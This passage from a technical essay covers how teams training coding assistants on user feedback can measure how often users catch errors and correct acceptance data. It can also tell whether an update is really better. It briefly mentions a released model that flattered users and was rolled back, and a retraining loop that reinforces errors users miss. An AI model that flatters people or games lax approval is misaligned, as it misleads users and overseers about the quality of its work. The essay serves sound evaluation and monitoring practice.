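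The labelling model labelled 98.9% of user evaluations as fair, but this doesn't show that the engineers caught most errors. The model received the assistant's text, but only summaries of the commands and edits it made. If the summaries omit a bug, or the model fails to detect a bug the user also missed, it will label a mistaken approval as fair. Judging fairness reliably requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as a test that runs the code.

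The training results show that these engineers' feedback contained useful information. Ordinary training on the conversations, which treated all the assistant's responses as equally good, produced a model that solved 54.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bug fixes scored by tests. A method that made well-received responses more likely and criticised ones less likely reached 59.8%. On an internal benchmark, ordinary training scored 14.8% and the feedback-based method scored 28.1%. These comparisons don't show how much the fairness label contributed.

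*The Verification Horizon* also tested a simpler method that only changed how much weight each response received. Discarding the criticised responses by giving them no weight lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving them 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%. A criticised response can contain one bad step among many sound ones, and the model still learns from the sound ones.

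### Ranking the signals

A team can judge each signal by what the user must have noticed to produce it. This ranking is a starting point based on the evidence above, and the order may differ between products.

| Signal, from most to least informative | What the user must have noticed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An error message from running the output | Only the message, because the computer found the fault | The user's own setup may have caused it |
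| A specific correction | A particular fault and, usually, how to fix it | It may be a personal preference or an objection to an unfamiliar style |
| A rejection or complaint without a reason | Something that seemed wrong | Nobody can tell which part was wrong |
| A rephrased request | That the answer didn't meet the need | The first request may have been unclear |
| Praise | Something they liked | The answer may be flattering, harmful or only look right |
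| Acceptance, silence or a new request | Nothing | The user may not have read the output |

Deletions and rewrites are about as informative as specific corrections if the log records what the user changed and a check confirms why. Otherwise they are about as informative as unexplained rejections. Code that stays in the codebase is the least informative feedback unless somebody has tested or reviewed it since.

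The team should then test the ranking against later outcomes. It can draw a random sample of outputs for each signal and check which were wrong, using new tests, production failures or reviewers who don't know how the user reacted. The outcome must not depend on the same user noticing the fault.

A *likelihood ratio* shows how much a signal changes the odds that an output is wrong:

likelihood ratio = odds of an error given the signal / odds of an error overall

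A ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information about errors. A ratio above 1 means an error is more likely when the signal appears, and a ratio below 1 means it is less likely. The raw share of errors is a worse way to track a signal because it falls when the model improves, even if the signal is no more informative.

In this made-up example, new and experienced users each receive 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, so the overall odds of an error are 100 to 900, or 0.111.

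| Signal | New users: wrong / all | Likelihood ratio | Experienced users: wrong / all | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific correction | 32 / 40 | 36 | 9 / 10 | 81 |
| Rephrased request | 24 / 60 | 6 | 4 / 20 | 2.3 |
| Acceptance | 44 / 900 | 0.46 | 87 / 970 | 0.89 |

A new user's acceptance cuts the odds of an error by more than half, so it is weak but real evidence. An experienced user's acceptance barely changes the odds, so the team should stop treating it as a sign of quality unless they can use independent labels to correct it. Specific corrections from both groups remain valuable, but the team should still check that the fault is real and that the fix would help other users.

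The team should repeat this test for each level of experience with the product, and again after any large change to the model or interface. Both groups should receive the same checkpoint and similar tasks. The team would need to review about 600 accepted outputs from each group, spread over many people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the 4.9% and 9.0% error rates.

When a model revises an answer in response to a user's comment, the reviewer should first read the comment and check whether the fault existed, whether the new answer removes it and whether it introduces another. The team can mix in some false corrections to find out how far this check rewards mere obedience. If a model adopts a false correction and the reviewer marks the issue as resolved, the check isn't measuring quality. The reviewer can then compare the old and new answers overall, but that comparison shouldn't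 override a test that shows the fault is gone.

### Whether experienced users give better feedback

Experience could well improve users' feedback. People who have used an assistant for months know its usual mistakes, so they know where to check and can describe a fault precisely. They are less likely to blame the model when their own request was unclear. They also interrupt coding agents more often than new users do, which is consistent with closer supervision.

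*The Verification Horizon* describes its engineers' feedback as high-quality and based on clear technical reasoning. But it doesn't compare these engineers with less experienced people, and being a senior engineer isn't the same as having long experience with an assistant.

The made-up figures in the table show how the claim could be true of each comment but not of the feedback as a whole. Experienced users' corrections are right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for new users. But experienced users point out only 9 of the 100 errors, while new users point out 32. Experienced users' knowledge of the model can also mislead them after an update, as in the earlier date code example.

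Even accurate feedback can limit learning when there is too little of it. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, models learned only from attempts that a simulated shopper had clearly and correctly approved. Each model got at most seven examples in two weeks, none of them a failure. Three of the five models scored between 54 and 61 out of 100, but the other two stayed between 14 and 19. Models trained on every attempt known to have succeeded averaged 63, with almost no variation.

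To confirm that experienced users give better feedback, a team would have to show that these users catch at least as many planted errors as new users do, including kinds of error the model has only recently begun to make. Experienced users should also reject no more correct outputs than new users do when the style is unfamiliar. The team would need to follow the same people from their first weeks of using the model.

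A training experiment could then measure how useful the feedback is. The team would train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on labels from new users and the other on labels from experienced users, and score both with independent tests. It should run this comparison once with equal numbers of labels and once with all the labels from equal numbers of sessions. If the experienced users' labels produce the better model only in the first comparison, their individual judgements are better, but these users give too few labels per session to make up for the errors they let through.

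## Collecting independent feedback and correcting the rest

A team needs some judgements that don't depend on what the model usually does or on how closely users check its output, because more labels from the same users won't reveal errors they all miss. These judgements cost far more than clicks, so most teams can afford only a few and have to use them to correct the rest of the feedback.

### Showing users other outputs

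Users can only judge what they see. Suppose an assistant uses library A for 95% of one kind of task and library B only when a request is unusual. The team can't tell from the log how B would do on ordinary tasks. If the team makes the assistant use B for a random tenth of requests, users judge both libraries on the same mix of work. The team should also record how likely the system was to show each output. It can then give more weight to labels on rare outputs, as if users had seen both libraries equally often.

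Showing alternatives gives some users worse outputs. If alternatives are right 85% of the time and the usual outputs 90%, showing alternatives in 2% of requests adds one wrong output per 1,000 requests. That may be acceptable for the layout of a function, but not for a command that changes a live database.

Some teams already have useful variation in their logs. Clicks on search results depend partly on where a result appears on the page. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) estimates that effect without shuffling results, by comparing logs from several ranking systems a company has already run. A company that served several checkpoints in the same month could compare them in a similar way, as long as the type of task didn't determine who got which checkpoint.

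When the team chooses outputs at random, users see a different set but judge each output the same way. If *f* exceeds *v*, they still accept familiar errors more often than unfamiliar correct outputs.

### Asking for a judgement before the answer

People who have seen a model's answer tend to move towards it, so a team can ask for their opinion before showing it to them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first on their own and then with an AI's estimate in view. For the same first estimate, the final estimate was about 4.4 points higher when the AI's estimate was 10 points higher. A 10-point difference in the first estimate went with a 5.5-point difference in the final one. The AI influenced the pathologists whether it made their answers better or worse, and its influence seemed to grow under time pressure. A team that trained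 on the final estimates would be training the next model partly on the previous model's output.

Judgements people make before seeing the model's advice are much less tied to the model. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, participants' initial judgements matched the AI's recommendation in 62.5% of cases, with a correlation of only 0.233. This low agreement shows that participants' answers weren't copies of the AI's, though it doesn't show that they were right.

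Before seeing the assistant's code, a developer can say what a correct result must do without writing the whole function, which would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. For example, before the assistant fixes the date display, the editor could prompt the developer to say what a customer in Tokyo should see for an order placed at noon in London. The team can turn the answer into a test and run it on the assistant's fix and on the output of later checkpoints. If the question takes 30 seconds to answer and appears once in 50 requests, someone who makes 100 requests a day spends a minute a day on it.

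Hurried users may type anything to get past the question, and a developer who never thinks about time zones won't mention them. Asking first also can't undo a change in standards that has already happened, such as the one in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces. The team should therefore ask newcomers and people who don't use the product the same questions.

### Using raters from outside the product

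A blind rater doesn't know which model produced an output, what the user decided or which style is usual. The team gives the rater the request, the relevant files and the output, but leaves out the assistant's own summary because a line such as "all tests pass" could influence the rating. Ideally the rater has never used the assistant, so the rater's standards can't have come from it.

Reviewing 400 outputs at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, and the work is hard. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found it difficult to review large agent-written changes or changes across several files, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Raters from outside the project may do worse, because they don't know why the code is the way it is. For example, they may reject a correct change that depends on an agreement with a customer.

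Two raters who work separately can help the team estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The first rater found 40 of the second's 50 errors, or 80%. If the first rater found 80% of all errors, there are about 75 in total. Together the raters found 70, so about five remain. This assumes that they overlook different things. If both ignore time zones, or both ask the same AI tool for help, the estimate will be too low. The team can check for such shared gaps by planting known errors in the material the raters review, as it does with users.

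### Waiting for delayed outcomes

Later events can reveal errors that the person who accepted the code never noticed. For example, a customer might report a wrong date, the program might crash, or a colleague might revert the change (remove it from the codebase).

The disadvantage is the delay. Suppose colleagues revert 20% of wrong changes within 30 days and 40% within 90 days. If a team counts all reverts to date, a version released a month ago will appear to make half as many errors as an equally bad version released three months ago, so the team has to compare changes at the same age. A loop that retrains every five hours could complete 432 rounds before a 90-day outcome arrives. Delayed outcomes can therefore show that the loop has gone wrong, but they can't guide each round.

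Outcomes also miss many errors. In this example, 60% of the wrong changes have not been reverted after 90 days. A security hole may cause no trouble until someone exploits it. Errors in busy parts of the codebase surface sooner because more people work there. Colleagues also revert good code when a requirement changes. Reviewers should therefore read a sample of the reverted changes to find out why they were reverted, and a sample of the surviving ones to look for errors nobody has caught yet.

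### Keeping a set of labels made without the model

A reserved set contains tasks that people solved or judged without seeing the model's output. This matters because, in the study by Levy and colleagues, clinicians who saw the software's suggestions marked fewer of the terms it had missed. The clinicians and the software also tended to make different kinds of errors, so even imperfect human labels can reveal errors that the model makes routinely.

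The team should divide the set into two parts. It can train on one part, as in the earlier time-zone calculation with checked examples. It should never train on the other, because it needs those tasks to measure whether the model has improved.

Expert labels are expensive, and Levy and colleagues collected more than a hundred hours of work from 18 clinicians. A reserved set of tasks also goes out of date as users bring new ones, and annotators may use an AI assistant without saying so to finish sooner. The team could replace a tenth of the tasks each month and keep the rest for comparison. The set should include requests that users have given up on, which the team can collect through surveys.

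Another way to get such labels is to switch the assistant off for a random share of ordinary tasks, though this may change how people behave on the other tasks. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges as following an algorithm's recommendations more readily when more of their cases come with one. If that assumption is right, developers who lose the assistant for a fifth of their tasks will check it more closely on the rest. Their labels would improve, but their detection rate would overestimate everyone else's. The team can test this by switching the assistant off for 5% of tasks in one group and 20% in another.

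### Recording what each user saw and checked

An approval is easier to interpret if the team knows what was on the screen. Yet only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions. For each decision, a useful record would contain:

- the checkpoint, the exact output and the chance that the system would show it
- whether the user saw the full change or only a summary
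- which files the user opened and which tests the user ran
- how long the decision took, and whether a person or an automatic rule made it
- how long the user has had the product

Such records let the team treat some acceptances as better evidence than others. An acceptance is good evidence that the code includes a time zone if the developer first ran a test that would have failed without one, but it is no evidence if a rule approved the change.

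But a user can be active without checking the right thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks, typing, gaze and heart signals of 36 people as they completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes visibly failed them. Participants often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread the evidence they had.

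The record is therefore better evidence that a user didn't check carefully than that they did. Someone who accepts 300 changed lines after two seconds hasn't read them, but someone who scrolls through them for five minutes may still not have understood them. Users also tend to open outputs that already look suspicious, so the outputs they inspect aren't typical. A detailed log of what employees read is a form of surveillance, so the team should tell users what it records and delete the details once it has made the labels.

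### Interfaces that bring checking back

A product can try to improve how well users check AI work, rather than work around their poor checking. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that make people think before they accept an AI's work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft based on it, and three of the five plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

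The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance (accepting a faulty plan or draft) the most, and they didn't increase mental load. Adding the what-if exercise brought no further benefit and may have done harm. But participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so a team that chose its interface by user preference would have chosen the less effective one.

The benefit may be small. Ghosh and colleagues also asked people how ready the AI's work was before and after the exercise. People who answered the assumption questions changed their rating more often than the control group, but the effect size was only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible association. The sessions lasted about an hour, so they provide little evidence of how people would respond after seeing the same questions hundreds of times.

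Results from other fields are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot behaviour, reviews earlier experiments in which making people commit to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explaining the AI's recommendation. But three similar designs did not reduce bias when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In other studies, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

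That last result suggests making errors easier to find. A coding assistant could show the same order date as it would appear in London, Tokyo and New York, so that a developer could quickly spot a missing time zone. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, so running more tests automatically may help more than asking people to concentrate. In interviews before the experiment, one user recalled that discovering a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". The researchers could not tell how long the renewed attention lasts.

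Simple friction is less promising for tools that people use all day. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists extra clicks and disclaimers among the ways to slow people down. But a permission prompt already requires an extra click, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw in such prompts.

A team could ask its more demanding questions in only a small random share of sessions and get better labels from those sessions. It would have to measure *v* separately for sessions with and without the questions. Otherwise, a change in how often the questions appear could look like a change in the users or the model.

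### How search engines correct for trust

Search engineers have long had to correct their usage data. People click the top result partly because they see it first and partly because they trust the engine to put good results at the top. When the engine is trained on those clicks, they count as evidence that its ranking was right.

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, described this with a *click model*, a formula for the chance that someone clicks a result. At a given position on the page, let θ be the chance that the user looks at the result. Let ε⁺ be the chance that a user who looks will click a relevant result, and ε⁻ the chance that the user will click an irrelevant one. If γ is the chance that the result is relevant, then:

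click rate = θ × [ε⁺γ + ε⁻(1 − γ)]

When the researchers fitted this model to search logs from Gmail and Google Drive, they found that users who looked at a relevant result rarely skipped it, whatever its position. But users clicked irrelevant results much more often near the top of the page than lower down.

The formula is easier to use when rearranged:

click rate = αγ + β, where α = θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻) and β = θε⁻

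Here β is the click rate that even a useless result gets at that position, and α is how much higher the rate is for a relevant one. Mathematicians call such a relation *affine*, because it multiplies a quantity and then adds a constant. To recover relevance from clicks, a team has to reverse both steps:

γ = (click rate − β) / α

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proposed this correction and proved that reweighting clicks alone can't do the same job, except in very unusual cases. The settings from one of their simulations show why.

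| | Top result | Fifth result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user looks (θ) | 100% | 20% |
| Click rate after looking, relevant result (ε⁺) | 98% | 94% |
| Click rate after looking, irrelevant result (ε⁻) | 65% | 13% |
| Overall click rate, relevant result | 98% | 18.8% |
| Overall click rate, irrelevant result | 65% | 2.6% |
| Corrected value of a click | +1.06 | +6.01 |
| Corrected value of no click | −1.97 | −0.16 |

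Multiplying clicks on the fifth result by about five makes up for the people who never looked at it. Relevant results then score almost the same at the top and in fifth place, at 0.98 and 0.94, but irrelevant results score 0.65 and 0.13. Any multiplier that makes the irrelevant results equal will make the relevant ones unequal. The affine correction also subtracts an amount each time a result appears in a position that attracts undeserved clicks. On average, relevant results then score 1 and irrelevant ones 0 in both positions.

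Agarwal and colleagues tested a reweighting method in live Gmail search, with about 100 million searches per version. It raised the share of searches that led to a click by 0.33% compared with a method that corrected only for position. This is weak evidence that the results were better, because trust also affects clicks. Vardasbi and colleagues simulated users on two public collections in which experts had judged the relevance of each result. With more than a million clicks for training, their correction beat the alternatives in every setting. With few clicks, it did about as well as the others or slightly worse.

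A search company can estimate these click habits from its logs because similar results appear in different positions. Agarwal and colleagues noted that shuffling the results gives only one average click rate per position, which can't separate how often people look from how often they click wrongly. They therefore alternated between estimating users' habits and estimating relevance. A single code suggestion has no position on a page, so a team can't compare the same code at high and low levels of trust in this way and has to measure *v* with planted errors.

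### Correcting acceptance data

The simplest version of the correction assumes that users accept every correct output. The rate at which they accept wrong ones, 1 − v, then takes the place of β, and *v* takes the place of α. If *A* is the observed acceptance rate and *q* the true share of correct outputs, then:

q = [A − (1 − v)] / v

This is the same as dividing the rejection rate by *v* to get the share of wrong outputs. Suppose users accept 98.3% of outputs and *v* is 0.17. They reject 1.7%, so 0.017/0.17, or 10%, of outputs are wrong, and the model is right 90% of the time.

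The correction fails if *v* changes without the team noticing. In this table, the model is right 90% of the time in every row.

| Actual detection rate | Observed acceptance | Corrected with v = 0.17 | Corrected with the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 98.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.10 | 99.0% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 90.0% |

Acceptance rises by only 1.2 percentage points from the first row to the last, but the outdated correction makes the gain look like 7.1 points. A team using an old value of *v* could be more misled than a team that never corrected its figures.

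A fresh measurement of *v* helps only if it is precise. If the team measures 5%, give or take 2 points, and acceptance is 99.5%, the share of correct outputs could be from 83% to 93%.

Mistaken rejections cause further trouble. If users reject a share *r* of correct outputs, the formula becomes:

q = [A − (1 − v)] / (v − r)

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, *v* is 0.05, and users reject 1% of correct outputs. Acceptance is then 98.6%, and a team that ignores the mistaken rejections will conclude that the model is right only 72% of the time. When *r* equals *v*, the formula divides by zero, because users accept right and wrong outputs equally often and their decisions contain no information about quality. When *r* exceeds *v*, as it can for unfamiliar correct outputs, a rejected output is more likely to be right than an accepted one. Vardasbi and colleagues point out the same two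 cases for clicks.

#### Why correction needs so much data

Dividing by *v* also magnifies random variation. The variance of the corrected figure is the variance of the acceptance rate divided by v²:

variance of q = variance of A / v²

The multiplier is about 35 when *v* is 0.17 and 400 when it is 0.05. If a holiday week or a confusing new button moves the acceptance rate by 0.2 points, the corrected figure moves by 1.2 points in the first case and 4 points in the second.

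With independent labels, part of this increase cancels out, because the acceptance rate varies less when nearly everything passes. Even so, a team would need 6.4 times as many user decisions as expert-checked outputs to get the same precision at a detection rate of 0.17, and 22 times as many at 0.05. User decisions are so easy to collect that this might still be worthwhile, but the labels are unlikely to be independent. With the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, labels on the same kind of output can never give more precision than 20 independent ones. The standard error of the corrected figure would stay above 31 percentage points when *v* is 0.05, however many decisions the team collected.

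When a model is trained on individual decisions, the correction gives an accepted output a reward of 1. A rejected output gets −4.9 when *v* is 0.17 and −19 when *v* is 0.05. These rewards average 0 for wrong outputs and 1 for correct ones, as they should. But when *v* is 0.05, a single user who rejects a correct output by mistake cancels 19 acceptances.

A better formula can't solve this. An interface that raises *v* from 0.05 to 0.17 cuts the number of independent decisions the team needs by more than two-thirds and lets users catch more errors in their work. Correction is most useful where people still check fairly often and the team measures how often they do.

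### Deciding whether to release an update

A team can't judge an update by any single measure. It should track the acceptance rate, the detection rate and the error rate on independent checks together, and look at high-stakes outputs separately. It should also track how often users reject outputs known to be correct. The table shows what different combinations of results probably mean.

| Acceptance | Detection rate | Independent error rate | Likely explanation | Response |
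|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Down | The model has improved | Release |
| Up | Steady | Steady | Users bring easier tasks or reject fewer correct outputs | Replay older requests before deciding |
| Up | Down | Steady | Users check less | Hold, and stop treating acceptance as a sign of quality |
| Up | Down | Up | The loop reinforces errors that users miss | Roll back, then retrain from reserved data |
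| Down | Steady | Down | Users reject a better but unfamiliar version | Extend the trial and measure *f* |
| Down | Steady | Up | The model is worse and users notice | Roll back |

A rise in acceptance fits four of these rows, and a new seeded-error test will narrow them down.

To compare error rates, the team should run the old and new versions on the same tasks. Suppose that in every 100 tasks, the new version fails 5 that the old one got right and succeeds on 3 that the old one failed, so the error rate rises from 10% to 12%. The team needs about 1,600 shared tasks for an 80% chance of detecting this increase, or about 3,800 per version if each version gets different tasks. With shared tasks, the team can also see which ones only the new version fails and warn users who rely on them.

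#### Catching slow decline

Small changes can be hard to detect from one week's figures. Suppose the team checks 200 outputs a week and expects 20 errors. If the error rate rises to 12%, it will find about 24, which is within the normal variation of about four either way. But over ten weeks it will find about 40 more errors than expected, while the normal variation is typically about 13. A *cumulative sum* chart adds up these weekly differences and signals an alarm when the total crosses a limit. The limit has to account for the weekly checks, since checking more often makes a false alarm more likely.

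*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of chart to study how doctors' trust affects monitoring. The models predict which patients will come to harm without extra treatment. Doctors are more likely to treat patients whom a model rates as high risk, and once a patient is treated, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The researchers therefore monitored only the patients who had received no extra treatment.

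In one set of simulations, patients' actual risks changed at a known moment, making the model's predictions less accurate. Depending on how much they trusted the model, doctors ignored it, treated patients in proportion to the predicted risk, or treated nearly everyone above 50% and nearly nobody below it. When the risks changed most for high-risk patients, greater trust substantially delayed the alarm that the model had become less accurate, because trusting doctors treated those patients, which removed them from the monitoring data. When the risks changed most for both the highest-risk and the lowest-risk patients, trust made little difference and may have shortened the delay. Over-trust therefore harms monitoring most when the model gets worse for the patients whose treatment removes them from the data.

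The equivalent danger for a coding product is that the assistant gets worse at database code just when developers have stopped reading the database code it writes. A monitor that relies on users' corrections would then receive hardly any for database code, where they are needed. The team should independently check a random sample of outputs, plus extra outputs from areas where users check least. Feng and colleagues similarly mention randomly withholding the model's recommendations from some patients where this is ethical.

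Retraining can also delay the alarm or keep it from sounding. In simulations, continual retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients after a large change in the patients' risks. After a small change, the alarm sounded in fewer than half the simulations, often because retraining had already restored the model's accuracy. On real surgical records, a fixed model that predicted nausea and vomiting set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained one stayed accurate. But these models learned from measured medical outcomes, whereas retraining on users' approvals can make errors more common without setting off the alarm.

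The method works only if the data for monitoring stay separate from the data for retraining. It also assumes that any bias in who gets treated stays constant. In the worst case Feng and colleagues tested, doctors changed how they made decisions just as the model got worse, and the chance of detecting the problem fell by 30%. They consider this combination unlikely in hospitals, but it could be more common in a product that retrains on use, where a single release can change both the model and the way people check it.

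#### Holding, retraining and rolling back

A team should hold back an update if the only evidence for it comes from the kind of signal that trained it, as when a model trained on acceptances wins an A/B test on acceptances. The team should keep the current version in service while it plants errors, runs the reserved tasks and waits for some delayed outcomes. It should set the limits before it sees the results, because otherwise a popular new version will create pressure to explain away a bad score. For example, it might allow no measurable increase in high-stakes errors and at most one extra minor error per 100 tasks.

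Retraining from reserved data makes sense when independent checks find an error that users keep approving. The team should go back to the last checkpoint that passed the independent tests and train it on checked examples, test results and specific corrections that reviewers have confirmed. It can also use any acceptances it still has from before *v* fell. If the reserved set is small, the team should limit how much training can change the model, because the model can learn the peculiarities of a few hundred examples.

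When a released version is already doing harm, the team should roll it back without waiting to understand the cause, because its faulty outputs are entering users' work and the labels for the next round of training. OpenAI began restoring the earlier GPT-4o within days of releasing the version that flattered people. A quick rollback is possible only if the company has kept the old checkpoint ready to serve. The team should also mark all the labels collected from the faulty version so that they don't enter later training unnoticed.

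Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo changes in how carefully users check the model's output. If users caught 17% of errors when that checkpoint was first released and catch 5% now, more of its mistakes will get through than before. The team needs to measure *v* again before it resumes training on user feedback.
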